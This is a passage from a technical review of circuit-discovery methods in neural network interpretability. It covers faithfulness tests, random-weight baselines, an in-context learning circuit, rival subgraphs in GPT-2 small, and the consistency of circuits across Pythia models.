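for every input within a small distance of the test images. For networks that classify images, the output here is the logit of the right class. The researchers join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then give it to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. They did this for four small vision networks.

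| Network's task | Parts | Ordinary circuits that passed | Ordinary circuit size | Proved circuit size | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Recognising digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Recognising objects in small photos | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

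Most of the circuits that the researchers found by testing samples failed on some input close to the images used to find them. The proved circuits were only slightly bigger. The researchers also proved that some circuits stay faithful across a whole range of replacement values for the missing parts. Circuits found by replacing those parts with zeros or averages passed that test only 33 to 63 percent of the time.

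These guarantees are far stronger than anything available for language models, but the networks are tiny. The largest has 72 parts, while GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. A proof also covers only inputs near the chosen images. It shows that the circuit's output matches the model's, but not how the circuit works.

### How the replacement value changes a score

All these scores also depend on the replacement values. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's usual average output. They also decided against averages over their original prompts, which all repeat a name. Those averages would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect.

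*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating just the circuit, on both the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with values from similar prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. So some of the damage from removing a circuit may come from the replacement values.

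### Explanations of random networks

Méloux and colleagues recommend running the whole analysis again on networks that can't contain the supposed mechanism, such as copies of the model with random weights. If the method finds equally good explanations there, the original result is not evidence of anything the model learned. They propose a simple test:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (number of random networks + 1)

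If none of 20 random networks matches the real network's score, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, *p* is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the result is unconvincing.

They tried this on probes, simple classifiers that learn to read some property from a network's activations. For each layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, they trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

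A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "awful". The probe's success shows that the activations carry information already in the text, not that BERT computed anything about sentiment.

Circuits can have the same problem. Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks in random models are an example. Méloux and colleagues suggest several alternatives to a fully random network, which isn't always the best comparison. Researchers can reset a single block of layers to test whether the result depends on what that block learned, or use a partly trained copy to test whether it depends on the later stages of training. They can also shuffle the right answers or apply a random rotation to the activations. Some of these controls take no more compute than a single run of the model.

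Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a low bar. In the two-path example, a circuit with only A would easily beat random networks but leave out half the mechanism.

### A circuit for in-context learning

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied many of these tests to few-shot learning. Their prompts contain sentences with made-up labels, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, and the model has to label a new sentence. Since the labels are arbitrary, the model can't have memorised which label goes with which kind of sentence. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

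They studied three open models with three to four billion weights. In Qwen3-4B, from Alibaba, the circuit works roughly like this:

1. At each label in the examples, about 20 heads in the middle layers record the class of the sentence before it, such as "complaint".
2. At the end of the prompt, two heads encode the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 "reader" heads attend to the labels whose recorded class matches and copy them. They resemble induction heads, but they match classes instead of tokens.
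4. A separate signal represents whether any label has occurred more than once. When none has, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and favour no label.
5. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

To test the first step, Gao and Gao replaced the sentence in one example. A sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, while a sentence of the other class reduced it by 2.87. Transferring only what heads in layers 21 to 29 read at the label tokens reproduced 2.35 of those 2.87 nats. This is good evidence that the labels carry the sentence's class and that the sentence's other details hardly matter.

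Gao and Gao also used new prompts to test whether the heads were necessary. Removing 20 readers reduced the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Removing 24 brakes raised it by 1.39. Removing any single head changed it by at most 0.14. Gao and Gao explain that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs contributions from at least seven heads. They didn't run Wang and colleagues' version of the minimality test, which can show that a head matters once others are removed.

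Gao and Gao set the weights of a small transformer by hand, as researchers did for the curve detectors, and the transformer reproduced the circuit's main behaviour. They also trained small transformers from scratch. When the training data made copying useless on prompts without a repeated label, the signal in step 4 appeared in all four runs that learned the task. It didn't appear when copying a matching label was always a good strategy.

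### Why a higher score can be a worse match

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and the later MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head with its output on a similar prompt. They replaced outputs only at the end of the prompt, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

Their first version of the test was flawed because the replacement outputs often came from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of made-up labels, so they still contained useful information about the answer. With labels such as "foo" and "bar", a circuit of 79 heads seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats. After they corrected the mistake, the same heads did worse than it by 0.28 nats.

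The corrected margins, in nats, were:

| Heads kept | Labels like "foo" | Rarer labels like "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All (the intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random heads, about as many as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for 79 heads as about 60 percent of the margin. In this version of the test, the figure was 49 percent for the first kind of label and 59 percent for the second. They then added 110 heads they had found by studying prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". With all 189 heads, about a sixth of the model's total, the margin was more than twice the intact model's.

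Gao and Gao take this as evidence that the circuit is complete in the layers that contribute most to the task. It is good evidence that the 189 heads can choose the right label without the other heads. But faithfulness measures distance from the intact model in either direction, and the 189 heads are less faithful than the 79, with gaps of 0.89 and 1.26 nats compared with 0.28 and 0.47. Even random heads have smaller gaps, 0.65 and 0.98, although they deviate in the opposite direction and mostly lose the ability to do the task.

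The larger circuit overshoots because the heads it leaves out, on balance, lower the margin. When the researchers removed the leftover heads in the later layers, the margin rose. The same thing happened in GPT-2 small when the circuit left out the Negative Name Movers. With the rarer labels, the intact model's margin of 1.14 makes the right label about 3 times as likely as the wrong one, while a margin of 2.40 makes it about 11 times as likely. The 189 heads therefore explain how the model can find the right label, but not why the intact model's margin is so small.

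## Does each behaviour have one circuit?

Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task, which implies that each behaviour has a single mechanism in a particular part of the network. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. Tests of circuit-finding methods often rely on it too. In some tests, methods are scored on whether they recover one known circuit, and in others on whether they find the smallest circuit that works, which makes most sense if there is a single essential circuit to find.

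### Rival explanations of a tiny network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense, that is, whether the usual tests rule out at least one of two conflicting explanations. To find out, they trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

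A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either case. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ.

Some researchers find a subgraph and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Neither approach gave a unique result when tested on XOR. Many subgraphs computed the function perfectly, and a single subgraph had several valid interpretations. A search for two candidate algorithms found both in the same network, each in more than one place, and every match had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

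Part of the problem is that researchers have to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If researchers count any output above 0.5 as 1, the neuron computes "A or B". If they count only outputs above 1.5 as 1, it computes "A and B".

Different explanations can coexist if they answer different questions or simplify in different ways, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues ruled this out by holding the question and the type of simplification fixed. They discuss accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. That would be enough for many practical purposes, but not for someone who wants to know which steps the network takes. An explanation can also easily match XOR by coincidence, because XOR has only four possible inputs. Language models have far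 more inputs for an explanation to match, but also far more subgraphs that could match by coincidence.

### Two subgraphs with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues looked for rival explanations in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, the method that trains masks to find sheaves (subgraphs that perform a task with everything else set to zero). After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

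loss = DiscoGP's usual loss + *λ* × overlap loss

overlap loss = (1 / number of edges in the graph) × the sum of σ(*l*) over the edges of the earlier sheaf

Here *l* is the number that training adjusts for each edge, and the sigmoid σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1. A higher value means the new sheaf is more likely to keep the edge. Suppose a graph has ten edges, three of them in the earlier sheaf, and the new search gives those three edges values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The overlap loss is 1.8/10 = 0.18. If other edges can do the same job, training can lower the first two values to 0.1, which reduces the loss to 0.03.

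On the indirect object task, this produced one sheaf with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance would give but still small. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, the two sheaves overlapped by 5 to 11 percent and each scored at least 91 percent. Across 20 searches on the indirect object task, only 11 edges appeared in every sheaf, while 7,382 appeared in at least one.

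The penalty accounts for some of this variety. Without it, two searches that differed only in their random starting points overlapped by 18.5 percent. The sheaves overlap more, by 64 percent, when compared by components instead of edges. But each sheaf uses around 70 percent of the components, so random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 percent.

Other search methods were unstable too. ACDC tests the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order, and changing that order gave circuits averaging 353 edges, only 174 of which appeared in every circuit. Edge attribution patching found different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

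### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then kept only the edges that many sheaves had in common. With 11 edges left, the subgraph still gave the right name more than 90 percent of the time. They tried every smaller combination and found a sheaf with just three edges that was right 86.7 percent of the time. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

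The wiring suggests how this works. Head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Movers, which normally attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. In the three-edge sheaf, the head's queries and keys receive nothing from the prompt, so it should attend to all positions equally. It would then lower each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs. If each mention lowers the logit by 1, "John", which appears twice, drops by 2 and "Mary" drops by 1, so "Mary" ends up higher. If this is right, the sheaf succeeds because a head that normally lowers the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one now does the reverse. That would make the sheaf a poor description of how GPT-2 does the task.

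Deleting any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while deleting any two reduced it to about 31 percent. This is strange because the three edges form a chain, so deleting one should break it.

Removing all three edges from the sheaves found with the overlap penalty cut their average accuracy to 52.3 percent, about the same as guessing. When the researchers barred new searches from using the three edges, they found no sheaf that was right more than 80 percent of the time. But the search succeeded again when they separated the prompts by the order of the names. They conclude that no single edge is essential to the task. The separate tasks are much easier, though, because the right answer is always the first name in one set and always the second in the other. A circuit can therefore produce the right answer from position without detecting which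 name is repeated.

### Why many subgraphs could work

Chen and colleagues explain the variety with a counting argument. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the correct name's lead. Keeping the edges that add 1 and 4 gives a lead of 5, and so does keeping the edges that add 2 and 3, though the two pairs share no edges. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of edges, so in a large graph many subsets should give nearly the same result. The small differences don't change the top prediction as long as every logit moves by less than half the gap between the top two.

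More precisely, suppose a circuit keeps *s* edges and its effect consists of *D* numbers, one for each logit on each prompt. If no edge changes any of these numbers by more than *B*, and results that round to the same multiple of δ count as equal, the number of distinct results is at most

(⌈2*sB*/δ⌉ + 1)^*D*

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more ways to choose *s* edges than this, at least two choices must match. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges from 20. With *D* = 1, *B* = 1 and δ = 0.1, there are at most 201 results, so an average of about 900 choices share each one.

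The guarantee weakens quickly as *D* grows. The proof uses one edge for each head and MLP, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and about 9 × 10^46 subsets. With 100 prompts and only three distinguishable results on each, there are about 5 × 10^47 combinations of results, so no two subsets would have to match. Matches are much more likely in the finer graph that the researchers searched, because it has vastly more subsets. But the proof also relies on the effects of edges roughly adding up. In the three-edge sheaf they don't, since each edge is useless without the other two. The theory makes it plausible that many circuits work, but the experiments are better evidence that they do.

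### Copying common and rare words

Makou and colleagues also found many different circuits for one task, but they interpret them as versions of a single mechanism. They kept the task fixed and changed only how often the tokens in the prompt occur in the model's training data. Each prompt had five random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens, and then the first five again. The model had to output the target.

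The researchers took all the tokens in each prompt from one of four frequency bands, except in a control condition that used tokens from all four. They used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across the bands. Within each band, the most common tokens were about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. The researchers then used ACDC to search for a circuit in each of five Pythia models, with three separate datasets for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

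The circuits differed by word frequency. In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5 percent on average, and two from different bands by 36.6 percent. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more edges. A researcher who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the models process rare words separately.

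To test that, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added the edges that appeared in only one. They measured how much the additions improved accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the edges' own condition

If the extra edges were specific to rare words, they should help much less with common ones. In Pythia 1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in their own condition and by 73.3 points in the others, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. Across the five models, transfer efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Random edges added only 1 to 3 points, so the extra edges did help, but almost equally for every band. Only 1 to 2 percent of the extra edges appeared in all three searches for their own condition, so most depended on the particular search.

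Swapping activations between prompts led to the same conclusion. The researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the inserted activations at least 94 percent of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The shared edges also included the familiar copying mechanism. In Pythia 1.4B, all 25 heads with the induction pattern were in the part common to every condition.

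The models' predictions settled later for rarer tokens, about 78 to 90 percent of the way through the layers, than for common ones, at 61 to 72 percent. Makou and colleagues don't know why. They call the differences between the circuits "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but seem to compute the same thing.

### Scoring edges or whole components

Earlier studies could miss this partly because most don't test the exact edges they report. Edge-level scoring keeps normal values only on the circuit's edges, while source-level scoring keeps them on every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit.

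Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D, and a proposed circuit contains only the edge from A to B. Edge-level scoring corrupts what A sends to C and D, while source-level scoring leaves it intact. If the answer depends on the edge from A to C, the circuit will fail the edge-level test but may pass the source-level one.

Scoring a circuit at source level instead of edge level can greatly change its measured accuracy. Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia 1.4B. This shared core was right about 12 percent of the time at edge level, and its accuracy was 85 percentage points higher at source level. In the smallest model the difference was 22 points. A source-level score can therefore be high even when a list of edges leaves out most of what the task needs. Because the shared core is an incomplete circuit, these figures don't mean that published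 circuits are overrated by 85 points.

The shared core was incomplete because requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict. When the researchers kept edges that appeared in at least three conditions, they recovered nearly all of the full circuits' edge-level accuracy in the four larger models. They recommend running a search several times and keeping the edges that most runs find.

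### Would these tests detect separate mechanisms?

A failure to find different computations means little if the tests couldn't have detected them. Makou and colleagues therefore ran the tests on their small transformers that either copy or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. They used the six of ten trained models in which ablations had confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components.

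In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent on average and circuits for different rules by 21 percent. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other (average transfer efficiency was −0.06). The same tests that found no separate mechanisms for rare and common words could therefore detect separate mechanisms when they existed.

The models in this control were built to have a sharp division, so the tests might still miss subtler ones in ordinary language models. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, which would hide a circuit that used the same edge at different positions for different words. The main experiment covers one family of models and one very simple task, though the researchers repeated part of it on subject–verb agreement, where transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99. One of the five models, Pythia 410M, did 1.9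 percentage points better on the band its circuit came from.

### One circuit for several mechanisms

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that a search can also make the opposite mistake, combining several mechanisms into one circuit that looks good. Rai, Geva and Yao searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks separately, then on an equal mixture of the two. One task was addition. In the other, the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them. As before, a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the model.

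| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task fails on the other task's prompts, so the tasks seem to need different mechanisms. But the mixed circuit does well on both, and its score doesn't show that it combines two circuits. Of its edges, 28 percent are in both separate circuits, 15 percent are only in the addition circuit, 55 percent are only in the boxes circuit, and 2 percent are in neither.

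What researchers call a single task may involve more than one circuit. Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kinds of words, then tested whether a circuit for one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one case, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

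The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms, because a failure in one direction may just mean that the harder version needs extra steps. The circuits were also limited to 5 percent of the model's edges, so some may have failed because they left out part of a shared mechanism.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. In all seven pairs, this mostly separated the two versions, and in four of them it produced circuits that each covered a different version. In the other three, it wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

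### Several mechanisms or several samples?

Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves are alternative mechanisms that all operate in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which mainly act when another component is missing. One of their own results makes this hard to accept. When they removed the 1,158-edge sheaf and kept everything else, including 1,193 of the other sheaf's 1,289 edges, the model chose the right name only 46.2 percent of the time. If the other sheaf were an independent mechanism, the model should still have been able to do the task.

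The 96 shared edges may be vital to both sheaves, or the remaining edges may interfere with the second sheaf when they aren't set to zero. The search also favours this outcome, because its completeness loss rewards a sheaf for including edges that the rest of the model needs. In any case, the second sheaf can do the task on its own but doesn't seem to work as a separate path in the model.

Some of the variety probably comes from the search itself. The three-edge sheaf seems to make a head work against its normal role, which is possible only because the search sets almost everything else to zero. The scoring rule also matters. The two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4 percent when Edge Pruning only had to favour the right name, and by 34 percent when it had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Fewer circuits can succeed when they must reproduce more of the model's behaviour.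 Running the sheaf search on a network with random weights would help show how much freedom the search still has.

The best explanation for copying is a single mechanism with spare connections, and each search keeps a different selection of them. Makou and colleagues have direct evidence that searches are unstable and that several small subgraphs can do the same job. Their results are also consistent with independent pathways inside the model, but they say that confirming these would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

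This explanation doesn't fit every task. A model may use partly different mechanisms for questions about different items in a list, or for sums with longer first or second numbers. Narrow tasks such as copying probably have one redundant mechanism, while broader labels such as "addition" probably cover several. Counting the edges two circuits share won't distinguish these cases. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, the median overlap was 54 percent for pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions and 55 percent for those that transferred in only one. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative.

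### What stays the same across training and models

The same mechanisms keep appearing in different models, which suggests that circuits aren't mostly accidents of a search. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using copies saved over the course of 300 billion tokens of training. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Name Movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the indirect object task.

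Individual heads sometimes stopped doing a job later in training and other heads took it over, but the overall procedure for the indirect object task stayed the same. The procedure was also similar in small and large models, although larger models used more components. Some details differed, such as the effect of the heads that suppress copying. These heads reduce GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, but in Pythia they help by reducing the preference for the wrong one.

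Other researchers have found similar consistency. Makou and colleagues' review mentions heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", in several families of models, and similar circuits for verb agreement in English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. These results support a modest version of Olah and colleagues' 2020 claim that similar circuits form in different networks. But they mostly concern what heads do and in what order, and the same job can involve different edges.

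Circuits can also be stable across prompts without being specific to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures, across six tasks and five models, how much of one prompt's circuit consists of parts that appear in the circuits for at least half of that task's prompts. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the median was 88.6 percent with EAP-IG, the search method based on averaged gradients. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The circuits were consistent largely because they contained the same MLPs, which the model needs for almost everything.

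Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the median share of recurring neurons was only 3.9 percent. The search method also mattered a great deal. For circuits of heads and MLPs, those found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task overlapped by just 23 percent, while those found by EAP-IG for two different tasks overlapped by 56 percent.
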